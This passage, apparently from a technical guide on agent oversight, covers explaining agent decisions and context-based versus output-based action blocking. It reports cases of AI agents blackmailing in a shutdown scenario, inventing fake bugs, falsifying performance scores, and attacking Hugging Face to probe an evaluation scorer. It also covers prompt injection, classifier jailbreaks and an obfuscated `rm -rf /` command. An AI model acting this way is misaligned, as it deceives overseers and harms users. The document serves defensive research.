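OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. It saw no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. An agent that picks the wrong Meyer isn't trying to evade anyone, so these results may have little bearing on ordinary mistakes. But they do mean that a developer can't conclude a factor played no part just because Astra's reasoning doesn't mention it.

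Future designs could make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass data through the same layers several times and so do more computation without producing any text. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all.

### Changing the input or the reasoning

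A developer can apply the removal test directly by altering the model's input, even if the model is available only through a provider's service. The main difficulty is deciding what to alter. A developer without a hypothesis could divide the input into parts and remove each in turn. With 40 parts and 20 samples each, this takes 800 calls to the model, plus 20 with the input unchanged. Some edits also have side effects. If the developer deletes a search result that a later message refers to, the model's action may change because of the broken reference rather than the missing information.

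A similar test shows whether a sentence in the written reasoning made a difference. Suppose the agent wrote "Customer 17 was active last week, so this must be her" before it noted 17. The developer keeps the reasoning up to that sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and compares the continuations that give this reason with those that don't. With s for the sentence:

```
effect(s) = P(a | earlier reasoning, then s)
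          - P(a | earlier reasoning, then something else)
```

If the agent chooses 17 about equally often in both groups, the sentence only justified a choice that the model would have made anyway.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues used this kind of resampling on agents in *Thought Branches* (2025). In one of their test scenarios, an AI assistant with access to a company's e-mail discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning may mention self-preservation. The sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail the executive, although a reader would naturally take them for the motive. The researchers also found that a model may bring back an idea after someone removes it, so a fair test has to keep the idea out of the rest of the reasoning too.

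Resampling requires the model to continue from a half-finished chain of thought. Developers can do this with open-weight models, but hosted services often don't allow it.

### Measurements inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model for factors that appear in neither its reasoning nor its answer. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers try to establish what these numbers represent and how they lead to the output.

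An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps behind one output. To draw one, researchers train a "dictionary" that breaks activations down into features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. They then run the model on a prompt, note which features are active, and estimate how strongly each one raises or lowers the later features and the output. For the choice between the two Meyers, they could trace the difference between the model's scores for "17" and "71" back through the graph. A strong path from a feature for "first item in a list" would support the explanation that the model chose based on the order of the results.

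*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) points out that training the dictionary is expensive and that someone still has to interpret each feature. Each graph also covers only one computation, so graphs suit a short prompt better than an agent's tool call, which may follow thousands of tokens of reasoning.

Their own method, published in July 2026, is cheaper. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on. For each layer l, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation h_l would shift the activation in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts:

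```
J_l       = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l
lens(h_l) = softmax(W · norm(J_l · h_l))
```

W is the table the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts shows what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than its effect in a single text.

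In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby", which shows that its report depended on what the lens had picked up.

The same experiments show why a model's account of itself can be incomplete. The lens captured only 6–7% of the variation in a concept's activations. Swapping this part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%. A model can also use information without having it ready to report. When Claude continued a passage, it supplied an adjective where the grammar required one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only if the researchers had asked Claude to name the part of speech.

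Those tests used short prompts, but Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to transcripts from safety audits, several of which involved agents. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert a fake one. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. Another agent edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the agent typed the false values.

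A word in the lens doesn't prove that the concept caused the action. To show that it did, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this in the blackmail scenario, where words such as "fake" and "fictional" had appeared in the lens while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the e-mails. They removed the directions for these and related words and ran the scenario 180 times with the change and 180 without.

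| | Unchanged | With the directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

Recognising that the scenario was artificial therefore lowered the blackmail rate by 7 percentage points. It was one reason the model behaved well, but apparently not the main one, because the model still declined to blackmail in 93% of the altered runs, mostly on ethical grounds.

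The researchers also tested causes by having Claude Haiku 4.5 take over from agents in 27 long transcripts and report on progress. The agents had failed to find a bug and invented one. A grader scored the reports from 0, for admitting the invention, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. Training the model to write ethical reflections when interrupted and asked for them lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked for a reflection during the test. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but made no difference to the model without this training. This is good evidence that those concepts produced most of the improvement, but it concerns a short report at the end of a run, not the choice of a tool call in the middle of one.

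The lens also names only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its output makes no sense to human readers. It doesn't show how concepts relate, so in the Meyer run it might display "first" and "17" without revealing whether the position in the list was the reason for the choice. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practised behaviour may bypass the representations that the lens detects.

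Both the lens and attribution graphs require the model's weights and its activations at every layer. Developers who pay to use a closed model get neither, so only the provider can make these measurements. Developers can try the lens themselves on an open-weight model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives a small example.

### Inferring motive from 1,300 transcripts

Investigators of a real incident may have little besides the trace. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research to investigate, among other things, why the agents had joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents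 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to other agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. To study motives, these analysis agents tagged every reason expressed by the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as looking for solutions or for records of other agents' runs. At least 86 of the 100 received both tags, so these counts can't show which motive mattered more.

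The analysis agents also picked a main motive for each of the 100 cases. The motive concerned the scorer in about 60% of them and solutions or other agents' runs in roughly 30%. METR says the two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want to see other runs for a reason besides finding a solution.

The circumstances also give some support to this conclusion. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, and they had worked out how to generate the secret strings that served as proof of success. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a string. As METR understands it, OpenAI never implemented that check, so someone who studied only the scorer would have found no reason for the agents to attack Hugging Face for information about it. The agents' written reasoning revealed the false belief that led them to do so.

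METR qualifies the result, noting that the investigators didn't have time to inspect the tags in detail. They had caught analysis agents making serious mistakes elsewhere, such as overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. Some of the attacking agents had run on GPT-5.6 Sol too, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

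The trace was also imperfect, since at least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, although the cases METR found were obvious, small-scale tests. A search found no evidence that agents planned to manipulate their written reasoning to fool the scorer. To check that the record was reasonably complete, the investigators had an analysis agent trace 100 random messages back to their source, and it found the exact action behind 93 of them.

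The investigators couldn't run a removal test on most of the agents because about 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. With access to it, METR could have returned agents to the point where they joined the attack, told them how the scorer really worked, and measured how many still joined. Without such a test, the conclusion rests on the reasons the agents gave and how well those reasons fit the circumstances. METR's cautious wording seems right for this evidence.

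### Whether a useful account is enough

Some developers may only want an explanation that helps them improve the agent, even if it isn't faithful. Testing every factor takes hundreds of calls to a model, while a plausible story may suggest a good change straight away. This is reasonable when a fix works regardless of the cause. For example, if the harness blocks the deletion of any account whose e-mail address doesn't match the request, it will protect the other Jana Meyer's account whether the agent was misreading dates or taking the first name on the list.

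But many fixes work only if the developer has identified the right cause. A developer who believes the agent's explanation about activity dates might hide the dates. In the invented example, this would only lower the chance of the agent choosing customer 17 from 90% to 85%. The developer would fix the actual problem by changing the search tool to request more details whenever several customers match.

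The right fix in the Hugging Face case also depends on the motive. If the agents were mainly seeking answers, OpenAI could concentrate on protecting the datasets that contain them. If they were trying to fool the scorer, removing the impossible tasks from the evaluation would make more sense, since METR found that these drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. METR counts any training that reinforced the behaviour among those causes, and the agents' stated reasons may not reveal such training.

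A developer who prefers to start from a plausible explanation can still test the fix it suggests. In the Meyer case, the developer would hide the dates and sample step 4 again. If the agent still notes customer 17 in most samples, the developer needs a different explanation, or a check that stops the deletion even if the cause is unknown.

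## Blocking by output and blocking by context

A developer who wants to protect the other Meyer's account could have the harness refuse every call to `delete_customer`. It could instead look up record 17 and refuse only this call, because the e-mail address in that record differs from the one in the request. The first check needs only the call, while the second also needs the request and the customer database.

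### What the verdict depends on

An output-based block is a check whose verdict depends only on the text or tool call the agent has produced. A context-based block is a check whose verdict also depends on the context of the proposed action: the task, the earlier steps, the origin of the data used, the state of the environment and the permissions in force. With a for the action and c for its context:

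```
output-based block:     verdict = f(a)
context-based block:    verdict = g(a, c)
```

Under these definitions, either f or g can be a list of text patterns or a language model. A developer can find out which kind a check is by keeping the call the same and changing the circumstances. If the verdict can then change, the block is context-based.

Both "output" and "context" also have narrower meanings that can mislead. "Output" often means the agent's final reply. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, output guardrails run only on that reply, and separate tool guardrails check the arguments and results of tool calls. An output guardrail alone would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong customer's account, because it would check only the agent's reply afterwards.

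"Context" often means the text a model receives, but an action's context also includes facts that may be missing from that text, such as the fact that the database at Replit was shared.

A check can be called an output guardrail and still block by context. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) defines an output guardrail as a classifier that judges a reply together with the user's question. That makes it a context-based block, though one with very little context. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes guard models that receive more context, including the task and the agent's trajectory so far.

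### One e-mail in five situations

Suppose that an agent at a small company proposes this call:

```
send_email(
    to         = "dana@northfield.example",
    subject    = "Q3 summary",
    body       = "Hi Dana, the summary is attached.",
    attachment = "reports/q3-summary.xlsx"
)
```

Nothing in the call looks wrong. Whether the agent should send the e-mail depends on how it came to propose it.

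| Situation | Right verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Priya, who manages the accounts, asked the agent to send this file to this address. | Allow | The task |
| Priya asked the agent to send the file to Dana but gave no address. The agent took one from a web page that anyone can edit. | Hold until Priya confirms the address | The origin of the data |
| Priya gave the address, but the agent had earlier read a confidential salary file and copied part of it into the summary. | Block | The earlier steps |
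| Priya gave the address, but the company has declared a freeze on sending out figures until it announces its results. | Block | The state of the environment |
| Tom asked for the same e-mail. The agent is acting for him, and he may not send company figures to outsiders. | Block | The permissions in force |

In the third situation, the call contains only the name of the file, not the salaries in it. A check could open the attachment and search it, but it would then be using the state of the environment as well as the call. To enforce the freeze in the fourth situation, the company has to record it somewhere the check can read, which Replit had no way to do.

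*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) names wrong arguments, such as the wrong recipient for an e-mail, as the most common way agents go wrong while carrying out a reasonable plan.

### The argument from identical actions

The example supports a general argument:

1. An output-based block treats identical actions identically, because its verdict depends on nothing else.
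2. The same action can be right in one context and wrong in another.
3. A correct check allows the action where it is right and stops it where it is wrong.
4. So no output-based block is correct in both contexts.

The first premise follows from the definition and the third defines "correct", so only the second could be false. The e-mail shows that the second is true of at least some actions.

Suppose agents propose this exact e-mail 1,000 times, and it is harmful in 50 cases. The last row of the table assumes a context-based check that stops 90% of the harmful calls and 2% of the proper ones. Both rates are invented.

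| Rule | Proper calls stopped | Harmful calls let through |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 0 of 950 | 50 of 50 |
| Always block | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 |
| Block half of the calls at random | about 475 of 950 | about 25 of 50 |
| Context-based check | 19 of 950 | 5 of 50 |

Blocking at random lets fewer harmful e-mails through only by stopping more proper ones. A more sophisticated classifier wouldn't help either, because the 1,000 calls it would see are identical. Always blocking does less damage than never blocking only if a harmful e-mail does more than 19 times as much damage as stopping a proper one (950 divided by 50).

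A developer might try to get around this limitation by putting the missing information into the call. The e-mail tool could require an argument stating where the address came from, so the calls in the first two situations would differ. But if the model fills in that argument, it may make a mistake or copy a false claim from the web page. If the harness fills it in from its own records, the check is using context.

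Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, make a similar argument in terms of authority. They hold that toxic or defamatory text is harmful in itself, while the harm in an action depends on how the authority it uses compares with the authority the user granted. For example, the string `delete_user(7731)` is harmless as text, but whether it is harmful as an action depends on who asked for the deletion and whether they had the right to ask for it.

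Li and Zhao go further and claim that this information is also missing from the model's input, so that no training can make a model act safely. Their main example suggests this claim is too strong. In it, an agent retrieved text containing an instruction to delete user 7731 as a demonstration for "QA testing". A model trained to resist injected instructions carried out the deletion, as it did in 78% of such attacks, but the same model without this training refused. The input must therefore have contained some sign that the request was suspicious. The argument from identical actions depends only on the weaker claim that the call doesn't contain the information.

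*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tests output-based blocks in 24 scenarios where new information about the state of a system reverses which action is safe. Three of its checks receive only the proposed action: a filter for banned patterns, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4, and a language model with a fixed policy. A fourth check, a language model that also receives the state of the system, is included as an upper bound. Llama Guard scored 50%, which the paper attributes to its training on harmful content rather than harmful actions.

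The argument shows that a context-based block can be right in cases where an output-based block can't, but it doesn't show that the context-based block will be right. Neither kind of block helps when an agent fails to do something it should have done, because there is no action to stop.

### How keyword rules and content classifiers work

The simplest output-based block is a list of forbidden patterns. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that checks tool calls this way before they run. It first rewrites disguised commands into plain ones. For example, `r=rm; $r -rf /` hides the deletion command `rm` in a variable, so a simple search for `rm -rf /` would miss it. The system then compares every version of the command with 42 risk patterns and 170 rules, and the most severe matching rule determines the verdict. It can also match a call against earlier ones in the same session, which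 goes beyond output-based blocking.

Good patterns can distinguish between similar commands. AgentTrust blocks `rm -rf /`, which tries to erase the whole machine, but allows `rm -rf ./node_modules`, which removes packages that a developer can download again. Patterns are less reliable for a command such as `rm -rf ./data`, because `./` stands for whatever folder the agent is working in. The same text may delete test files in one folder and customers' records in another.

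Yang reports that AgentTrust reached the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 test cases. Yang also wrote the rules and labelled the cases, so the figure probably overstates the system's accuracy. Accuracy on 630 further cases was 96.7%, but only after Yang had added rules for cases that the system had missed.

A content classifier is a model that sorts text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the company builds one. Staff write rules in plain language about what an AI assistant may help with, such as college chemistry homework, and what it may not, such as making banned chemicals. They generate artificial examples from these rules and train the classifier on them.

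The developers then choose a threshold above which the system refuses. A low threshold catches more harmful text but also stops more harmless text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on Anthropic's system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for several of the versions they compared so that each would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations. The classifier described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) also outputs the type of harm and a confidence level, so an application can block clear cases at once and send doubtful ones to a stronger classifier or a person.

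An output guardrail applies such a check to the agent's final reply. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's version, which gives a language model the reply and a list of the agent's purposes. The model then outputs a single token, "allow" or "block". A similar check screens the user's request before the agent starts. Neither check inspects the tool calls in between, so a wrong deletion would go through if the request and the final reply both looked normal.

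### How often these checks are wrong

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 content classifiers on 5,000 replies from language models, 45% of them unsafe. The first row below shows the classifier with the best overall score on these replies. The other rows come from Uber's own benchmark, which mixes users' requests with agents' replies.

| Check | Harmful or out-of-scope text let through | Proper text stopped |
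|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, best of 18 on final replies | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Uber's model with only a general description of the agent | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| The same model with a list of forbidden requests | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| The same model with a refined list of permitted requests | 4.7% | 3.6% |

The list of forbidden requests failed mainly on harmless requests outside the agent's job, catching only 14.5% of them compared with 87.2% of attacks. The success of the list of permitted requests should be treated with some caution, because Pal and colleagues labelled the test messages with the same list that the guardrail used. They report that in production the guardrail lets through fewer than 2% of the messages it should stop and blocks fewer than 1% of those it should allow.

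With error rates like these, mistakes make up a larger share of blocks when harmful messages are rare. If 50 out of 1,000 messages are harmful, a check with the error rates in the last row would stop about 48 of them and 34 proper ones, so roughly four in ten of its blocks would be mistakes. A check with the rates in the first row would stop about 45 harmful messages and 140 proper ones.

Anthropic's classifiers make far fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. Part of the difference is probably that they look for a narrow class of harm, chiefly help with weapons of mass destruction, which hardly ever comes up in ordinary conversations. Wu and colleagues cover nine kinds of harm and include many prompts designed to get past safeguards. When those prompts were in code, such as a simple letter cipher, the score of YuFeng-XGuard-8B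 on final replies fell from 86% to 35%. (The score, called F1, combines how much harmful text a classifier catches with how often its alarms are right.)

Even harmful text can be hard to recognise without context. People testing Anthropic's earlier classifiers got a model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so its replies looked like cooking advice when classified on their own. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate classifiers for requests and replies with one that checks each reply together with the preceding conversation. This example counts against Li and Zhao's clean division, in which the harm of a text depends on the text alone.

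The benefit of that change is uncertain. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the combined one. The combined classifier's rate was about half as high, but with so few cases, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two were equally good. The combined classifier also cost about 50% more to run, until Cunningham and colleagues added a cheap first stage that sends it only suspicious conversations.

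### When the output is enough

The argument from identical actions doesn't apply to actions that are wrong in every context the agent could encounter, such as running `rm -rf /` on a machine that holds anything of value. For these actions, blocking by output is as accurate as blocking by context. It is also faster, and no justification for the command can change the result.

Exposed passwords are a similar case. If a final reply contains the password to a company's database, the harness can remove it without finding out who asked. The rule needs a clear scope, because the agent may have to pass the same password to a login tool. The harness can block the password in replies and outgoing e-mails but allow it in calls to that tool by checking only the output, since the call includes the tool's name.

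An output-based block can also be the better choice when an action has a few proper uses but a mistake would do serious damage. A company might forbid its agents to delete any production database and have an engineer do it in the rare cases when it is necessary. The rule will sometimes block an agent from making a necessary deletion, but each one takes only a little of the engineer's time.

Neither condition holds for calls like the e-mail to Dana. Most such e-mails are proper, people need them every day, and the harmful ones look the same.

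### When the context is missing, wrong or forged

A context-based block can use only the facts it receives. In the second e-mail situation, the harness may have no record of where the agent got the address. The cautious response is to hold any call that is missing a necessary fact. AgentTrust follows the same principle when its own check fails, sending the call for review instead of allowing it. But if the harness rarely records where data came from, this rule will hold most calls, and people who must approve hundreds of ordinary e-mails may stop reading them.

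Some facts are missing because nobody has stated them. If Priya tells an agent to "sort out the quarterly reporting", she hasn't said whether it may e-mail Dana. Li and Zhao's open problems include how to express what authority a user has granted for an open-ended task, and how much of it a system may infer.

Context can also be present but wrong. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or destructive. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the standard treats these labels as advisory hints. A check that relies on them will let through a deletion tool whose supplier labelled it read-only. Where possible, the developer should rely instead on a system that enforces the limit. For example, if the agent's database account has no right to delete rows, a mislabelled tool that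 uses that account cannot delete them. For a tool that another company runs, the developer may have no better information than the label.

An attacker may supply false context, as with the text that presented a deletion as part of "QA testing". A check that treats such text as a true account of the circumstances is easier to fool than one that ignores the circumstances. To guard against this, the check should take the user's identity from the login system and the request from the user's own message, and should not assume that what a web page says is true. The harness must therefore track where every piece of data came from, which becomes harder when the agent summarises a page, saves the summary and uses it ten steps later. This defence fails if the attacker has taken over the user's account.

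Even true and harmless context can cause errors when the check is a language model that reads everything together. She et al. gave five such models harmful questions, with and without related passages from Wikipedia. Adding the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on the questions and 8.4% of those on replies. Of these changes, 72% of those for questions were for the worse, as were 64% of a sample of 150 for replies. A single passage produced most of the effect, and instructing the models to allow for the extra text made little difference. A rule that looks up one field, such as whether a freeze is in force, doesn't have this weakness, but it can't decide whether an e-mail serves the purpose of a vaguely worded task.

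The right context isn't always enough either. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails that were given the user's instruction and the current state of the screen, and that judged single actions by agents operating a computer. The best guardrail was right in 79.9% of cases. In a second test, an agent without a guardrail completed 45 tasks but broke a safety constraint in 17 of them. The best guardrail reduced that number only to 15 and didn't increase the number of tasks completed safely.

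### Privacy, prediction and audit

To judge the e-mail to Dana, a check may need to read Priya's messages, the list of files the agent has opened and Tom's permissions. The developer running the check has no right to see some of this information. One solution is to give the check only derived facts, such as "the agent has read a confidential file", rather than the file itself. Storage needs similar limits. Pal and colleagues keep raw prompts and replies out of their routine measurements. They reduce or redact any text they retain for debugging, restrict access to it and delete it after a fixed period. But keeping less data leaves a company with less evidence when someone later disputes a verdict.

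Blocking by context also makes it harder to predict which calls the harness will refuse. A developer can check an output-based rule against a list of calls, but the result of a context-based rule also depends on the circumstances of each call, and five yes-or-no facts produce 32 combinations. Users may find it arbitrary if the harness blocks an e-mail on Tuesday after allowing the same one on Monday.

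A fixed rule still always gives the same verdict for the same call in the same context. If the harness records the facts it used and the rule that applied, it can show the user that a freeze began on Tuesday morning, and an auditor can rerun the check on the recorded facts. A developer can't test every combination of facts in advance, but can test those in which a single fact changes the verdict, as in the five e-mail situations.

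Checks that ignore context can also be hard to audit. Only a few of the classifiers that Wu and colleagues tested explain their verdicts. The researchers measured the word overlap between these explanations and the passages that justified the verdicts, and the best classifier scored 13.7% on final replies. An accurate explanation in different words would also score low, so this figure may understate the quality of the explanations. Still, an auditor would learn more from a stated reason such as "rule 12: freeze in force since 09:00" than from a classifier's unexplained "unsafe".

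## Rules that use the task, the history and the origin of data

The five e-mails to Dana needed different verdicts even though the call was the same each time. For a program to reach those verdicts, someone has to write rules that refer to the user's request, the earlier steps and the source of the address. A monitor then checks each proposed call against the rules and blocks any that breaks them.

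### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor sees the run so far and the action that the agent proposes next. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a mechanism of this kind can enforce. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, the sequence of actions must be enough to show whether a run complies, and nothing bad may happen in any earlier part of a run that complies:

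```
run r complies   implies   every beginning of r complies
```

Policies of this kind are known as safety properties. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give the example "send no message after reading file F", which a monitor can enforce by refusing the first message after the agent reads the file. They also give an example that a monitor can't enforce, "every request is serviced". However long a request has waited, the agent could still service it at the next step, so the monitor never detects a violation. A deadline would let the monitor detect a failure, but refusing further calls wouldn't get the request serviced.

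In the Meyer run, a monitor could therefore stop the agent from deleting customer 17, but it couldn't make the agent close Jana Meyer's account. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, acknowledge the same limit in the monitor they built at Google. If an e-mail persuades the agent to give up its task, their monitor does nothing because the agent makes no forbidden call. They also acknowledge that an agent could leak information through the order in which it makes permitted calls. For example, an agent that may send two harmless messages in either order can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question by choosing which to send first.

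### A policy written for one request

A personal assistant with access to a bank account might be asked to "refund the person who sent me money last week" and later to "summarize my inbox". It needs the tool `send_money` for the refund, but if the tool is also available during the summary, an attacker could use a malicious e-mail to steal from the user. A fixed policy must either allow the tool, which leaves the user exposed to this attack, or forbid it, which makes refunds impossible.

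In 2025 Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian, who both later worked on Sapien, proposed writing a new policy for each request. They call this contextual agent security. It works as follows:

1. A language model, the policy generator, receives the user's request and the documentation of the tools, and nothing else.
2. It writes a policy for this request.
3. The agent starts work and reads e-mails, web pages and other data that an attacker may have written.
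4. A program compares each call the agent proposes with the policy. Nothing the agent reads can change the policy.

Tiffany and colleagues argue that restraining one language model with rules from another is not circular, for two reasons. An attacker who hides instructions in an e-mail (prompt injection) cannot reach the model that writes the rules, and turning a request into rules is a more limited job than carrying out a long task. The first reason is stronger because it rests on how the system is built, while a limited job only makes mistakes less likely. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, object that nothing guarantees that a generated policy captures what the user wants.

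The simplest generated policy is a list of permitted tools, or allowlist. For the refund, it would contain `list_transactions` and `send_money`. The agent couldn't send e-mails, but it could still pay any amount to anyone. The generator can't put the right name and amount in the policy, because both are in the transaction history, which the agent hasn't read yet.

### Rules that refer to earlier calls

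Sapien solves this problem with policies that describe permitted sequences of calls and can refer to the results of earlier ones. The notation extends regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text:

| Pattern | Calls it permits |
|---|---|
| `a . b` | a, then b |
| `a + b` | Either a or b |
| `a*` | a, any number of times |
| `(a . b) \|\| (c . d)` | Both sequences, with their steps mixed in any way that keeps a before b and c before d |

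A policy can also store the result of a call under a name and test later arguments against it. Tiffany and colleagues describe the refund policy only in words, but in their notation it might look like this:

```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(paid_me),
           amount    = PREDICATE(was_received))

def paid_me(name):
    return any(p.sender == name for p in received_last_week(history))

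def was_received(value):
    return any(p.amount == value for p in received_last_week(history))
```

`@history` stores the list of transactions, and `received_last_week` picks out the payments that arrived in the past week. Suppose that only Lena sent money in that week, 40 euros, and that an attacker has hidden an instruction to pay Mallory in the description of an older transaction. Sapien would respond to the agent's calls like this:

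| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send Lena 40 | Refuse | The agent hasn't listed the transactions yet |
| List the transactions | Allow | Sapien stores the result as `history` |
| Send Mallory 40 | Refuse | Mallory sent nothing last week |
| Send Lena 400 | Refuse | No payment of 400 arrived last week |
| Send Lena 40 | Allow | Name and amount both pass |
| Send Lena 40 again | Refuse | The policy permits only one payment |

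The policy above still has a gap because it checks the name and the amount separately. If Mallory had sent one euro last week and the user's employer had sent 2,000 euros, the agent could pay Mallory 2,000 euros. A stricter policy could refuse to pay anyone unless exactly one payment had arrived.

To enforce a policy, Sapien turns it into an automaton, a set of states connected by the calls that lead from one to the next:

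```
START    -- list_transactions, store the result -->    LISTED
LISTED   -- send_money, if both tests pass      -->    DONE
```

Sapien refuses any call for which the current state has no transition. When a permitted call returns, Sapien stores the result if the policy requires it, then moves to the next state.

Sometimes a call fits the policy in more than one way. In an example from the paper, the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme to the accounts department and to answer a question from Bob. Each subtask begins with a search of the inbox, and the policy leaves the search words open. Sapien can't tell which subtask a search belongs to, so it keeps every possibility until a later call rules one out:

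| Call | Possibilities that Sapien keeps |
|---|---|
| Search for "Bob" | This was the search for the invoice, or the search for Bob's question |
| Search for "Acme" | The first search was for the invoice and the second for the question, or the other way round |
| Forward message 9 | The second search was for the invoice, since only that search returned a message from Acme |
| Reply to message 7 | The same. Sapien tests the reply against the result of the first search |

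This lets the agent work in whatever order it likes without losing the connection between each action and the data that justifies it.

Other requests leave even the choice of tools open. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list" and gives the address of a page, the generator can't know what the list contains. Sapien's policy then permits the agent to fetch that page and defers the rest of the rules. Once the page arrives, Sapien gives its text to the generator, which writes rules for the tasks on it. The generator is otherwise kept away from outside data, but Tiffany and colleagues justify this exception on the grounds that the user has given the page the authority to set tasks. Someone who can edit the list can therefore give the agent orders, but other pages the agent reads don't gain this authority.

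A policy can use a language model for yes-or-no checks that depend on meaning, such as whether an e-mail summarises a document. A text might trick this model into returning a false yes, but the attacker gains little because the agent's call must also pass all the other tests.

### How many attacks the policies leave open

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent and can make it propose any call. They asked whether the policy would permit any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They counted an attack as ruled out if the policy forbade a tool that it needs, and as possible if the policy permitted the benchmark's own attack or if a language model playing the attacker found another one that the policy permitted. They judged the remaining cases by hand. They assumed that every yes-or-no question to a language model would get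 the answer the attacker wanted.

One benchmark, AgentDojo, has 97 short tasks involving office work, chat, travel and banking. The researchers combined these with attackers' goals to make 949 cases. The other, Toolathlon, has 108 longer tasks and over 600 tools. It came without attacks, so the researchers wrote 212 goals that an attacker could pursue with the tools and data of the user's own task.

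| Benchmark | Ruled out by an allowlist | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range over four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

An allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool unrelated to the user's task. It does badly on Toolathlon, where the attacker can use tools already on the list. One attack aimed to change a candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation in an interview summary that the agent already had to write. Checking tool names, file names or call order cannot stop this. Of the Toolathlon attacks that Sapien did not stop, 84% depended on the meaning of content, mostly text the agent wrote.

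These figures describe a worst case and don't predict how often attacks would succeed in practice. An agent with no policy rules out 0% of attacks by this measure, yet only 25.2% succeeded when Palumbo and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks on an unprotected GPT-4o agent. Some attacks counted as ruled out might also still be possible, because the researchers could have overlooked a way for them to succeed in the cases they judged by hand.

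Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy, depending on the model. With an allowlist, they completed up to two fewer. On Toolathlon, Sapien came within 4% of the success rate without a policy when the agent ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash. When four models each ran a sample of 20 tasks, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without.

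The allowlist did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon, although its rules are looser, because its generator has to permit or forbid each tool completely. In one AgentDojo task, the generator withheld the e-mail tool as too risky, and the agent failed when the user's to-do list turned out to require a reply. Sapien deferred that part of the policy, then permitted a reply to the sender only.

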